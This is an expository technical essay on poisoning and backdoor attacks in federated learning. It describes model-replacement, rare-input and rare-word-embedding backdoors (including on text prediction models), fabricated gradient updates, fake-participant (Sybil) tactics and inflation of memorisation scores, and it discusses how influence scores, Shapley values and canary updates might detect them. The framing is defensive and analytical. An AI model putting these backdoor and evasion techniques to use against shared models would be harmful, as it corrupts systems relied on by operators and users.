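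The claim about limiting the length of updates holds up better. If the server limits updates to length 1 and 0.01% of devices are corrupt, the attacker can move the mean by 0.0001 per round on average, whether the server picks 50 devices or 6,500. Under a plain mean, one corrupt device is enough for an attack, so the danger depends on how many turn up. Once the server enforces a limit, the danger depends on their share of the updates.

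### Length limits and backdoors

Google researchers had made a similar case about backdoors two years earlier. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) trained a model on handwritten digits from 3,383 people and tried to make it read certain people's 7s as 1s. The attacker used model replacement. Honest participants also had some of the targeted 7s, correctly labeled.

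The server picked 30 participants per round, and in the main test of the defence one of them was always an attacker who knew the limit on update length. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. A limit of 3 meant the attacker could move the model by only 3/30 = 0.1 per round, which stopped the backdoor with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. A limit of 5 was too loose alone but worked when the server also added a little random noise. Without a tight limit, the backdoor grew weaker as the attacker's share fell below 1%.

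Earlier experiments had been less encouraging. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that limits and noise strong enough to stop their backdoor also made the model much less accurate at predicting words. With weaker settings, an attacker who controlled 50 of the 1,000 participants in a single round could still plant the backdoor.

The effect of a length limit seems to depend heavily on the task. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), a length limit cut the success rate of a CIFAR-10 backdoor from 90% to 26% without hurting ordinary accuracy. But three backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments still worked 60% to 70% of the time under a length limit, which is worrying for phone keyboards because they also predict text.

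### Backdoors on inputs that honest participants lack

A year after Sun and colleagues, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) targeted inputs that honest participants were unlikely to have. In *Attack of the Tails*, they trained an image classifier to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. CIFAR-10 contains aeroplanes but no Southwest ones, so honest training was unlikely to correct the mistake. In another test, the attacker labelled positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

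In one version of the attack, the attacker only poisons data, mixing the unusual examples with ordinary ones, and its devices train as prescribed. In the other versions, the attacker also controls the training procedure. It repeatedly pulls its model back to within a chosen distance of the shared one so that the final update stays under the server's limit. In one of these versions, it then enlarges the update as far as the limit allows.

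When an attacker took part in one round out of ten, the attacks in which it controlled training got past every defence tested, including length limits and Multi-Krum. Poisoned data alone also got past a length limit, though Multi-Krum stopped it on CIFAR-10. Rare-input backdoors therefore don't always require fabricated updates, and Shejwalkar and colleagues' estimates suggest that an attacker that relies on data might control ten times as many phones.

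Small pushes can add up when nothing opposes them. Suppose an attacker moves the model 0.0001 towards a backdoor in each round, as in the example with a length limit. Unopposed, the attacker moves the model 0.3 in 3,000 rounds. But if honest training undoes 1% of the accumulated change in every round, the movement levels off at 0.01, because the honest correction then equals the attacker's push.

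Wang and colleagues found that backdoors grew weaker when honest participants held some of the rare examples with correct labels, but remained fairly strong even when honest participants held half of these examples. Attackers who appeared less often needed more rounds, but still succeeded if training lasted long enough. The low frequency of attacks in a phone network is therefore less reassuring for backdoors than for availability attacks.

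Rare words may provide such targets in language models. A model stores a separate vector of weights for each word in its vocabulary, and honest participants who never type a word have little influence on that word's vector. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) confined the poison to the vectors of rare words. A limit on update length that was loose enough to preserve normal performance slowed the backdoor slightly but barely changed its final success.

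Defences that reject unusual updates can also reject honest ones. Wang and colleagues gave correctly labelled Southwest pictures to ten honest participants and ran Krum, which keeps only the update closest to the others. Krum never chose an update from any of the ten. A server that uses Krum to block rare-input backdoors may also prevent the model from learning about people whose data are rare.

The share of participants controlled by the attacker in these experiments was still high for a phone network. Wang and colleagues report that attacks succeeded when 0.5% to 1% of participants were corrupt. Across all of Gboard, 0.5% would be 5 million phones, fifty times as many as Shejwalkar and colleagues consider plausible for an attack using fabricated updates.

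A more recent test by Chen and colleagues partly supports both sides. It compared six backdoor attacks under random selection, with 1% to 10% of participants corrupt. Participants differed in their data, computing power and connections, and the attacker could not enlarge its updates. The server used plain averaging. On hospital records, three attacks that had worked under idealised conditions mostly failed, while the rare-input attack remained effective. Several attacks still worked well on images and text. On shopping records, one attack succeeded at one proportion of corrupt participants, but ordinary accuracy also collapsed, which would have exposed the attack.

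This federation had only 100 participants, with ten picked per round. Even at the lowest share of corrupt devices, the single corrupt device took part in about one round in ten and supplied a tenth of the updates in those rounds. Chen and colleagues also published results only for backdoors, so their experiments do not test Shejwalkar and colleagues' claim about availability attacks.

### Fake phones and small federations

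The estimated cost of an attack assumes that each corrupt participant needs a real phone. MPAF and PoisonedFL use fake participants instead. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists this tactic among the threats as a Sybil attack. If a server accepts emulated phones, the $25 price no longer applies, and the attacker's share depends mainly on how many of them the attacker can register.

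Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems keep fake devices out. They say a provider facing millions of fake accounts should improve its device checks before deploying federated learning at all. That is sensible advice, but it makes their conclusion conditional on those checks. They cite a news report that Facebook had closed 5.4 billion fake accounts in 2019, which shows how many accounts an attacker can create where registration is easy, but not how many could pass as genuine phones running Google's software.

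Shejwalkar and colleagues consider fabricated updates impractical when hospitals or banks train a model together. These institutions have professionally maintained computers and are bound by contracts, so one that attacks the shared model risks a lawsuit or criminal charges. The researchers did not test fabricated updates in this setting, but they did test poisoned data from the institutions' own customers or patients, with 50 institutions training together. The poisoned data had almost no effect when updates were combined with a plain mean, whether the malicious customers were spread across all the institutions or concentrated in a few.

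That result doesn't cover a dishonest institution or an attacker who takes over an institution's training computer. With ten members and a plain mean, one fabricated update per round can control the combined update. A length limit would reduce the attacker's pull to about a tenth of the total, which is still a thousand times the 0.01% in the phone example. The group is protected almost entirely by how hard it is to corrupt a member. Open training runs for language models have neither this protection nor that of large numbers, because they let strangers join and have few participants per round.

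### What is known about deployed systems

Published figures confirm that some rounds are large but also show that selection is uneven. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* reports that the older of two Gboard training systems ran 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 devices in each. That is 19.5 million places for 35.5 million available devices, or 0.55 per device. If every device had had the same chance of selection, about 42% would have taken part at least once. Only 23.9% did, because the server was more likely to pick phones that were available often or at unpopular times.

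An attacker could raise its share of updates by keeping its phones plugged in and connected to Wi-Fi all day. Devices that took part in the run did so 2.3 times on average, about four times the average for all available devices. If the attacker's phones took part that often, 0.01% of devices would supply about 0.04% of updates. The newer system, based on trusted hardware, reached more distinct devices, so this tactic would probably be less effective there.

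It is less clear which defences operators use. Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote in 2021 that deployed applications used only plain averaging. Chen and colleagues listed 14 software platforms for federated learning, nine of them from industry, and found defences against poisoning in only three: IBM's, Alibaba's and Flower, which began at a university. But a list of platform features doesn't show which defences operators add in live systems.

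Some operators may also limit update lengths to protect privacy. Differentially private training, which reduces what a model reveals about any one person, shortens long updates before adding noise. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) reports that production models now train this way. It also reports that Google has used secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the updates, to train Gboard models. The server then cannot shorten individual updates. Each phone would have to shorten its own, and a corrupt phone could skip that step unless it had to prove that it complied. Sun and colleagues noted in 2019 that researchers were still looking for efficient ways to produce such proofs.

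Neither Shejwalkar and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues describe an attack with fabricated updates on a live system. Both argue from simulations and from what an attack would require. The lack of a known case would be weak evidence of safety, because a small loss of accuracy is hard to notice. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a provider whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never find out that it could have reached 85%.

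The most useful missing figure is the fraction of accepted updates in a live training run that comes from devices with altered software. Counting hijacked phones would not give this fraction, because the server picks some phones far more often than others. To estimate how easily the fraction might grow, a provider could enroll its own altered phones through the ordinary channels and count how many pass its checks and how often the server picks them. It could then test whether those phones can plant a harmless phrase under the limit on update length that it actually enforces. If an attacker could realistically supply 0.5% of updates, rare-input backdoors would be a practical concern, even though availability attacks at that level did little against an enforced length limit.

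## Why standard memorisation measures do not fit a fabricated update

An operator can find out what a contribution did to a model by comparing the trained model with the one that training would have produced without it. Researchers who study memorisation already make this comparison for single training examples. A model memorises an example if it gets that example right only because the example was in the training set, and not by learning the general pattern from other examples. Several measures quantify this, and they suit most poisoned examples fairly well. They are harder to apply to a fabricated update for several reasons, some stronger than others.

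### The memorisation score and cross-influence

In *SoK: Memorisation in Machine Learning*, Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) take their formal definition from the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman. Let S be the training set and S∖i the same set without example i. The memorisation score of example i, also called its self-influence, is

mem(i) = P(correct on i after training on S) − P(correct on i after training on S∖i).

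Each P is an average over many training runs, because starting weights and batch order vary at random. "Correct" means that the model predicts the example's training label, even if that label is wrong.

Suppose a picture of a cat is labelled "dog". If 95% of the models trained with the picture answer "dog" and 4% of those trained without it do, its score is the difference, 0.91. For an ordinary, correctly labelled cat picture, the shares answering "cat" might be 99% and 98%, for a score of 0.01, because the models can learn to recognise the cat from thousands of other cat pictures.

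Cross-influence uses the same subtraction but tests a different example, j:

infl(i → j) = P(correct on j after training on S) − P(correct on j after training on S∖i).

A positive value means that example i helps the model with example j, and a negative value means that it makes the model worse on j. The memorisation score is the special case where i and j are the same example.

A high memorisation score doesn't indicate an attack. Real datasets contain many rare kinds of example, and Feldman argued that a model has to memorise some of these to do well on similar ones later. A correctly labelled picture of a rare cat breed can therefore score highly, and so can a mislabelled cat. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) criticise current frameworks for treating atypical examples and errors alike.

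Removing each example in turn would take at least one training run per example. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang reduced the number of runs by leaving out many random examples at once. If each of 1,000 runs uses a random 70% of the data, each example is present in about 700 runs and absent from about 300, so the same runs can be used for every example. Accurate estimates on large datasets still take hundreds or thousands of runs.

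### Cheaper substitutes

Because of this cost, researchers often use measures that need only one training run.

| Measure | What it records | What the person measuring needs |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | An estimate of how removing the example would change the loss | The example, the final weights and the curvature of the training loss |
| Loss curvature | How sharply the loss bends as the example's input changes | The example and the final model |
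| Learning speed | The model's average confidence or accuracy on the example during training | The example and the model after each pass over the data |
| Gradient norm | The length of the example's gradient | The example and the model |
| Privacy risk score | The probability that the example was in the training set, judged by the model's answers | The example and the model's answers |
| Exposure | How strongly a language model prefers an inserted canary to similar alternatives | A canary inserted before training, and the final model |

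Learning speed works as a substitute because a model usually learns common patterns first and fits odd examples later. If a model is tested after each of ten training passes and gets one picture right nine times but another only twice, it probably had to memorise the second. Li and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.85 between a low-compute measure of this kind and a consistency score that requires repeated training.

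Exposure is mainly used for language models. The tester inserts a canary such as "the random number is" followed by nine random digits, trains the model, and ranks all possible nine-digit numbers by how likely the model considers them. If R is the set of possible numbers, then

exposure = log₂|R| − log₂(rank of the canary).

A canary ranked first among a billion possibilities has an exposure of about 29.9, while one ranked in the middle has an exposure of 1.

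These numbers are substitutes for the memorisation score. Usynin and colleagues note that influence functions often correlate poorly with the results of actual retraining in deep networks, and that a large gradient can indicate a difficult example without showing that the model memorised it. Lukasik and colleagues (2024) found in *What Do Larger Image Classifiers Memorise?* that various substitutes missed basic trends in Feldman's score.

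### Why most poisoned examples fit

The simplest form of data poisoning attaches wrong labels to ordinary inputs. *Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains why a network has to memorise such examples. Randomly labelled pictures share no features that predict their labels, yet networks can fit them almost perfectly, so the networks must store something specific to each picture. The paper also cites an experiment in which a network could no longer reproduce the wrong labels after the neurons associated with memorisation were removed, though the removal may also damage performance on legitimate rare examples. Wei and colleagues infer that poison made by adding noise to inputs should also force the network to memorise more, because a typical input becomes atypical and finally meaningless as the noise grows.

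Usynin and colleagues describe adversarial training samples in similar terms. An attacker makes these samples atypical, so they have high self-influence. The researchers assume that the samples also have strongly negative cross-influence, and add that they can do severe damage even when they make up less than 1% of the training data.

Suppose an attacker adds a picture of a green car labelled "bird" to a training set. The model calls that picture a bird 90% of the time after training with it and 3% of the time after training without it, so its memorisation score is 0.87. Accuracy on someone else's green car is 70% with the poisoned picture in the training set and 96% without it, so the cross-influence is −0.26. The memorisation score measures how much the model learned the false label, and the cross-influence measures the harm.

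Standard memorisation measures fit subtler poison less well. *Witches' Brew* caused an error on one particular test picture by making almost invisible changes to training pictures. If the altered pictures keep their correct labels, the model would probably classify each one correctly even without training on it, so their memorisation scores could be close to zero. The harm would show up only in the altered pictures' cross-influence on the test picture.

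Measures that remove one example at a time can miss the effect of repeated examples. If an attacker submits 100 copies of a mislabelled picture, removing one leaves 99, and the model hardly changes. Each copy therefore scores about zero, although the hundred together do a lot of damage. An auditor can still find their effect by removing all the copies at once. Exposure, by contrast, rises sharply as the model sees a canary more often.

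### How the surveys treat gradient attacks

The claim that memorisation measures don't fit fabricated updates follows mostly from how the surveys define memorisation. Wei and colleagues come closest to drawing a boundary when they divide poisoning into data manipulation and model corruption. They note that model corruption generally occurs in distributed systems and say they will mainly discuss data manipulation. This choice limits the scope of their discussion but doesn't show that memorisation scores would fail on fabricated updates.

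Usynin and colleagues define every measure for a data sample, but one of the works they cite for the damage done by less than 1% of adversarial samples is a study of model poisoning in federated learning. A reader could take this to mean that self-influence and cross-influence also describe gradient attacks.

The 2024 journal version, *Memorisation in Machine Learning*, proposes to understand memorisation through an individual sample's influence on the model, and also covers adversarial actors. Li and colleagues distinguish rare classes, atypical examples within a class, and noise. These frameworks imply that standard memorisation measures do not fit a fabricated update, because a vector that nobody computed from an example is not a sample, let alone a rare or noisy one. Testing this claim requires trying to apply the formulas to such a vector.

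### No example to remove or test

To compute the memorisation score, an auditor compares how well models trained with and without an example predict its label. An attacker who writes an update directly may have no examples, in which case the score cannot be computed.

The auditor can adapt cross-influence by removing the attacker instead of example i. It trains one model with the attacker's updates and one without them, then compares the two on any test inputs. Self-influence has no equivalent, because an update has no label for a classifier to predict.

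Whether a memorisation score applies to fabricated features depends on the system. If a participant invents input pictures and trains on them honestly, the pictures are ordinary examples and the score applies. In vertical federated learning, a false embedding belongs to a particular customer, whose label the server knows. The server can leave that customer out of training, but this also removes the honest party's embedding, so the result mixes the effects of both. In a pipeline, a false activation may belong to an ordinary passage of text, and scoring that passage would attribute to the text an effect caused by the machine that falsified the activation.

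### Stand-ins for the missing example

An auditor who has only the update could search for an example with the same gradient and score that. In a neural network, such an example may not exist, because the update may lie outside the set of reachable gradients. Gradient inversion might find a picture whose gradient is close, but the auditor would be measuring a different attack. In Bouaziz and colleagues' experiments with the Adam optimiser, pictures that imitated reversed gradients did far less damage than the gradients themselves.

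Even when an exact stand-in exists, its score may not be meaningful. The linear regression from the earlier calculation has weights (1, 2), a target gradient of (3, −4) and a learning rate of 0.01. Infinitely many examples produce this gradient, and each moves the weights to (0.97, 2.04). Regression has no "correct" answers to count, so the score can be how much the step reduces each example's loss.

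| Input | Label | Loss without the step | Loss after the step | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, −0.4) | −10.5 | 50.00 | 49.75 | +0.25 |
| (3, −4) | −6 | 0.50 | 0.28 | +0.22 |
| (30, −40) | −50.1 | 0.005 | 2.88 | −2.88 |

The model learns a little from the first two examples. It was already almost right on the third, and the step takes it far past the correct answer. All three examples produce the same update and therefore the same model. An auditor could get a positive or a negative score for the same fabricated vector by choosing a different stand-in, and so can't conclude anything definite about the vector from the score.

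An honest participant usually trains on many examples over several steps, so its update may not equal the gradient of any one of them. The lack of a single matching example therefore does not prove fabrication. Unlike a fabricated update, an honest one comes from real examples, and someone with access to the participant's data could score each of them.

### An attacker that reacts to the model

Feldman's definition compares two datasets that are identical except for one example. This condition fails when an attacker reads the shared model in every round. Removing an honest person's example slightly changes the shared model, which changes what the attacker sends, so the final comparison reflects both the missing example and the attacker's response.

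In the small example with ten participants, nine send +1 and the attacker sends −19 to force the mean to −1. Suppose an auditor wants to know how much one honest participant influenced that mean. If that participant had stayed away, an attacker who could see the other updates would have sent

9 × (−1) − 8 = −17,

and the mean would still have been −1. The participant had no influence at all. But if the auditor just deletes one +1 from the server's records and keeps the recorded −19, the mean becomes −11/9, or about −1.22. The auditor would wrongly conclude that the participant had raised the mean by 0.22.

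This objection is weaker than the one about the missing example, because the definition allows any training algorithm. The auditor can treat the attacker's strategy as part of that algorithm, which gives every honest example a well-defined score. But the auditor would have to know the strategy well enough to simulate it in each run, and the attacker would still have no score.

The objection also applies to some attacks that use only data. An attacker who submits new pictures at every step, as in the experiments of Bouaziz and colleagues, reacts to the weights in the same way. An attacker who controls only the order of the examples can produce different models from the same dataset, but the score assumes that the order is random. The problem is therefore that the attacker can adapt during training, which fabricated updates make easier.

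### A ruined model with a score of −0.82

Suppose an attacker does hold one ordinary picture, which the model must sort into one of ten classes. Instead of the picture's gradient, the attacker sends a greatly enlarged gradient with its sign reversed. Over repeated runs, the finished model classifies the picture correctly 10% of the time if the attacker takes part and 92% of the time if it doesn't. If leaving out the picture means leaving out the attacker, the memorisation score is

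0.10 − 0.92 = −0.82.

An auditor looking for memorised examples would sort all examples by score and inspect the highest. This picture would be at or near the bottom of the list, below pictures that made no difference to the model. The auditor would normally conclude that the model hadn't memorised it, even though the participant who held it ruined the model.

The auditor could also inspect the lowest scores. A small, honest gradient step reduces the loss on its own example, so a score of −0.82 would be very unusual in honest training. That score would be a useful warning if the attacker had to hold a picture that revealed the attack.

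But the attacker can hold any picture. Suppose the ruined model labels every picture "ship". If the attacker's picture shows a truck, accuracy on it is 0% with the attacker and 92% without, so the score is −0.92. If it shows a ship, accuracy is 100% with the attacker and 92% without, so the score is +0.08. The attacker could send the same update and do the same damage in both cases.

Cross-influence is a more stable measure. If accuracy on other people's pictures also falls from 92% to 10%, the average influence on them is −0.82, whichever picture the attacker holds. An operator with a clean test set would notice this drop without computing influence, but would still have to find out who caused it.

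### A backdoor with a score of about zero

Suppose an attacker holds a normal picture of a red car and, to plant a backdoor, sends an update that makes the model classify green cars as birds. The model recognises the red car 92% of the time with or without the attacker, so the picture's memorisation score is zero. On green cars, accuracy drops from 90% to 5%, a cross-influence of −0.85.

Averaging over a test set hides even this effect. If one test picture in 1,000 shows a green car and nothing else changes, the average influence is −0.85/1,000, less than a tenth of a percentage point. The auditor would have to test green cars specifically, and so would already have to suspect what the backdoor does.

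With ordinary data poisoning, the training set would contain a green car labelled "bird", and that picture would have a high memorisation score. The auditor would find it among the high-scoring examples, but would still have to tell it apart from legitimate rare pictures. A fabricated update lets the attacker cause harm without putting any example in the training set that could reveal it.

Not every gradient attack uses this freedom. In the model replacement attack of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the attacker first trains on real backdoor examples, then multiplies the resulting update. If investigators seized the attacker's computer, they could score those examples and might find that the model had memorised them. The score would combine the effects of the examples and the multiplier.

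Self-influence can also miss subtle data poisoning, as the near-invisible changes in *Witches' Brew* suggest. That the harm falls on other people's inputs is therefore a reason not to rely on the memorisation score for poisoning in general. This problem is more serious for fabricated updates, because the attacker can pair any harm with an innocent example or with no example at all.

### What the server can calculate

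Most of the substitute measures require the training example, which federated learning keeps from the server. The server has the shared model from every round, so it could track learning speed if it also had the participants' pictures. It could ask participants to compute and report the measures, but an attacker who fabricates an update can also report a false low score.

The gradient norm comes closest to something the server can see, because the server can measure the length of each update unless the system uses secure aggregation. But attacks such as Min-Max keep their updates within the spread of honest updates, and an honest participant with rare data may send an unusually long one.

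The organisers can insert a text canary through a participant they control and measure its exposure. The result shows how readily the model memorises that kind of text, but provides no information about a stranger's update. Inserting artificial updates would be a different test.

GradScore, a method from Han Yang's doctoral thesis at the University of Essex, shows that defenders can adapt gradient-based measures to find suspicious participants. It measures how much a backdoored training example helps reduce the backdoor loss on other examples in the same batch. Attackers with many backdoored examples can score higher than honest participants, which helps defenders identify them. The measure is closer to cross-influence than to memorisation. It applies to attackers who train on poisoned examples, but an attacker who chooses the vector directly does not need any.

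The examples are unavailable only when the data is private. In the open language-model runs, the organisers have the examples because they assign public text to each participant. The scoring scheme in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* already compares how much an update improves the model on the participant's assigned text and on other text. This resembles comparing self-influence with cross-influence, but for a participant's whole update. It can expose a copied update, but it would not detect a backdoor that leaves performance on both texts unchanged.

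### Raising the score of harmless data

Memorisation scores can mislead even when every contribution is a real training example with an honestly computed gradient. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) studies sellers in a data market, where a platform may price examples by their influence on a model. A seller who can raise its data's scores may therefore earn more. The seller can change the inputs but not their labels, works alone and doesn't know exactly how the platform calculates the scores.

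Their most effective attack treats a picture as a matrix of pixel values and replaces it with the matrix's pseudoinverse, a generalisation of dividing one by a number. The attacker then rescales the result to valid pixel values. Inversion is extremely sensitive to small values. For example, changing 0.02 to 0.01 raises the inverse from 50 to 100. The new picture looks like nothing else in the dataset, so the model has to memorise its label.

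Do and colleagues motivate the attack with a theorem about algorithms whose memorisation scores stay low. Roughly, such an algorithm can't reliably answer questions whose answers depend heavily on one data point. They conclude that when a classifier is accurate enough, a seller can always find an example that will score highly. But the theorem as stated shows only that some algorithm with low scores has this weakness, so it doesn't guarantee that every accurate classifier has such an example.

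The experiments provide more direct evidence. The table shows the average memorisation score of unaltered pictures on a standard convolutional network, and how much the attack raised it, for each number of pictures the seller altered.

| Dataset | Unaltered score | Increase, 10 altered | Increase, 100 altered | Increase, 1,000 altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
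| House numbers | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

Do and colleagues trained only 100 models for each set of scores, so the estimates are rougher than Feldman and Zhang's. The increase shrinks as the seller alters more pictures, perhaps because the model begins to learn what the altered pictures have in common. Replacing pictures with ones from a related dataset was much less effective, raising the score by at most 0.08 on this network.

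Altering ten pictures also raised the substitute scores on another network, ResNet-18. The loss-curvature score rose by 0.20 to 0.35, the learning-speed score by 0.64 to 0.79 and the privacy risk score by 0.30 to 0.58, depending on the dataset. These scores use different scales, so the increases aren't comparable. A fourth attack, which altered pictures just enough for the classifier to get them wrong, changed each score by no more than 0.03.

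A person would probably notice the inverted pictures, which no longer look like digits or animals. Do and colleagues reply that nobody can inspect a large dataset by hand, and that pictures that look meaningless to people can still help a model learn. In their tests, the altered pictures received high scores without significantly reducing accuracy on clean pictures.

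## Measuring a participant's influence instead of a sample's

A fabricated update may have no training example behind it, but it does have a sender, and an auditor can leave the sender out. The auditor trains one model with everybody and another with everybody except participant c. The participant's influence on a chosen test set is then

influence(c) = loss of the model trained without c − loss of the model trained with c.

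The number is positive if the participant helped and negative if it did harm. The auditor doesn't need to know which data the participant had, or whether it had any.

As with cross-influence, the auditor can find a backdoor only by testing the inputs it affects.

### The cost of leaving someone out

*Towards Understanding the Influence of Individual Clients in Federated Learning* (Xue, Niu and colleagues, 2020) defines a participant's influence on the weights as the difference between the model trained without them and the model trained with them. The paper then uses that difference to derive the participant's effect on loss, accuracy or any other test result. Computing the exact value requires a complete training run for each participant. The hardest experiment had 100 participants and 2,000 rounds, so measuring everyone exactly meant 200,000 extra rounds. In a phone network, millions of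 phones would have to repeat their work. Two runs with the same participants also produce slightly different models, because the starting weights and the participants selected in each round vary at random, and one phone's effect may be smaller than this random variation.

Influence is harder to measure when attackers can stand in for one another. Suppose eight honest participants each send +1, and one person controls two more accounts and wants the mean to be −1. When both accounts take part, each sends −9. If the auditor reruns the round without one of them, the attacker notices and sends −17 from the other, so the mean is still (8 − 17)/9 = −1. By this test neither account has any influence, although removing both would bring the mean back to +1. An auditor who instead deletes one −9 from the server's records gets a mean of about −0.11 and holds that account responsible for a little under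 half of the damage.

Attackers don't have to adapt for this to happen. Removing one of 100 accounts that plant the same backdoor changes the model as little as removing one of 100 copies of a mislabelled picture.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, was designed to share out a result that several players produce together. An auditor adds the participants one at a time and notes how much each of them changes the result on joining. The Shapley value of participant c is the average of that change over all possible orders:

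value(c) = average of [result with c and everyone before c − result with everyone before c].

In the example, the eight honest participants stay in throughout, and only the two accounts are added. Whichever account joins first moves the mean from +1 to −1, a change of −2, and the other then changes nothing. Averaged over the two possible orders, each account gets a value of −1, and the two values add up to the full damage of −2.

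The calculation needs a result for every possible group of participants. Ten participants form about 1,000 groups, and 50 form more than 10^15. An auditor can sample some of the orders, or combine stored updates in different ways instead of retraining. But the auditor can't tell from stored updates what an adaptive attacker would have sent to a different group.

Even with exact values, an auditor could also miss an attacker with many accounts. If 100 interchangeable accounts together cause the same change of −2, each gets a value of −0.02. If joining is free, the attacker can make each account look almost harmless by registering more of them, so the auditor has to find out which accounts have the same owner.

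### Estimating influence without retraining

Xue and colleagues estimate a participant's influence during the original training run. If ε(t) is the estimated difference in the weights after round t, then

ε(t) = M(t) × ε(t−1) + (this round's average without c − this round's average with c).

The server can calculate the difference in brackets from the models it has just received. The term M(t) × ε(t−1) accounts for earlier rounds. If c had been absent, the other participants would have started this round from different weights, and M(t) estimates how much of that difference in starting weights would remain after their local training.

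Suppose the model has one weight, the learning rate is 0.1 and the curvature of the loss is 2. Each local step multiplies the difference by 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8, so about a third of it remains after five steps. With a curvature of −2, which can occur in a neural network, each step multiplies the difference by 1.2, so it is about 2.5 times as large after five steps. Over many rounds the estimate explodes, and in one of the test networks it reached the order of 10^11 for a single layer by round 200. Xue and colleagues therefore check each layer separately. Once the carried-over difference grows in a layer, they ignore earlier rounds for that layer from then on.

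The estimated influence on the loss had a correlation of 0.99 with the exact influence from retraining for logistic regression on artificial data, and 0.80 for a simplified network that read handwritten characters. The correlation fell to 0.62 for an ordinary network on the same kind of characters, with heterogeneous data. In that case, removing the 5% of participants with the lowest influence at round 1,500 raised the final accuracy from 76.1% to 76.5%.

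None of these participants was an attacker. The method also assumes that leaving someone out changes the weights only a little, which is reasonable for an honest participant but not for one who sends −19 when everyone else sends +1. The method may therefore be less accurate for fabricated updates than the correlations suggest.

To estimate the curvature, the server asks each participant for the gradients of 50 randomly chosen examples at every local step. With two local steps, a participant uploads 100 vectors, each the size of the model, on top of its usual update. Xue and colleagues call the overhead slight and say that their method reveals no private data, but gradient inversion may be able to reconstruct an example from its gradient. An attacker could also fabricate these gradients to distort the estimates of other participants' influence.

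Ignoring earlier rounds takes much less computation. *Influence-Oriented Personalized Federated Learning* (2024) averages the current models with one participant left out, measures the loss, and uses the result to set that participant's weight in the average. A setting called γ controls how strongly influence affects this weight. At γ = 0 all participants count equally, while at high values the most helpful ones can dominate. High values would therefore help an attacker whose model does well on ordinary data but also contains a backdoor.

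All these calculations require separate updates, so they don't work with secure aggregation.

### Canary updates

An auditor can also measure how much of an update the model retains, regardless of whether the update was useful. In *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning*, Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues (2023) do this by inserting fabricated updates to test how well differentially private training hides whether a particular person took part.

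Each artificial participant picks a random direction, called its canary. Whenever the server selects a participant, that participant sends a vector in its canary direction, scaled to the maximum allowed update length. When training ends, the auditor computes the cosine of the angle between each canary and the final model's weights. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

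A random vector with many entries is almost perpendicular to any vector chosen independently of it. For a model with d weights, the cosine with a canary that never took part is approximately normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. With a million weights, the standard deviation is 0.001, so a cosine of 0.01 is ten standard deviations from zero and practically never occurs by chance.

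Suppose a round has 100 participants and the canary has length 1, so it adds a vector of length 0.01 to the mean. Suppose also that the server applies the mean in full and later training doesn't change that contribution. The cosine is then about 0.01 if the final weight vector has length 1, but only 0.001 if it has length 10. A cosine of 0.001 is unremarkable for a single canary, but the average over 1,000 canaries would still stand out because its standard deviation is only about 0.00003.

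Andrew and colleagues inserted 1,000 canaries among 341,000 real participants in a word-prediction model with 4.1 million weights. Each participant took part in one round. The canaries lowered accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, and the test required no extra training run. They suggest that the operator of a live system could replace the updates of a few real devices with canaries, so that the test reflects how often the server actually selects devices.

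They express the result as ε, the measure used in differential privacy. At ε = 5, an observer who starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that someone took part can become 94% sure of it, but at ε = 1 only about 23% sure. In the table, noise is relative to the limit on update length. The upper bound comes from a mathematical proof, and the estimates come from the canaries.

| Noise added | Proven upper bound on ε | Estimate, observer sees every round | Estimate, observer sees only the final model |
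|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 45,800 | 4.60 |
| 0.0496 | 300 | 382 | 1.97 |
| 0.0986 | 100 | 89.4 | 1.18 |
| 0.2317 | 30 | 2.69 | 0.57 |

The very large values come from fitting normal curves to the cosines and extending them far beyond the data. One estimate, 382, even exceeds the proven bound of 300. A more cautious statistical method can't give a value above 6.24 with this many canaries. Andrew and colleagues warn that their estimates are not formal limits on what an attacker could learn. The last two columns still show that a canary is easy to find in the records of each round and much harder to find in the finished model. Canaries that took part two, four or eight times left a much stronger trace, which matters for attackers who send the same direction repeatedly.

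Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, use an even simpler canary, which is zero everywhere except for one entry set to the length limit. At each step they multiply it entry by entry with the noisy total and add up the results. After rescaling, this sum varies around 1 if the canary took part and around 0 if it didn't. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the auditor sets the threshold halfway between 0 and 1, a guess based on a single step is wrong 16% of the time. Averaging over 25 steps reduces the standard deviation to 0.1 and makes mistakes very rare. The method needs two training runs, while earlier audits needed thousands.

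Nasr and colleagues also consider auditors who may submit only an example. These auditors have to search for an input whose gradient is perpendicular to the typical honest gradient, whereas an auditor who can submit a gradient directly can use a random vector, which is already nearly perpendicular. *CANIFE* (2022) takes the example-based approach in federated learning. It pauses training at regular intervals, designs one canary example for the current model and runs 100 trials with it.

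On a small network for clothing images, Andrew and colleagues found that *CANIFE* gave an ε of 0.88, although an attack with random vectors showed that the true value was probably at least 1.82. Their own estimate was 6.8, and the proven upper bound was 34.5. Part of the gap arises because *CANIFE* calculates each round's value cautiously. But being able to write the vector directly also seems to help an auditor, for the same reason it helps an attacker.

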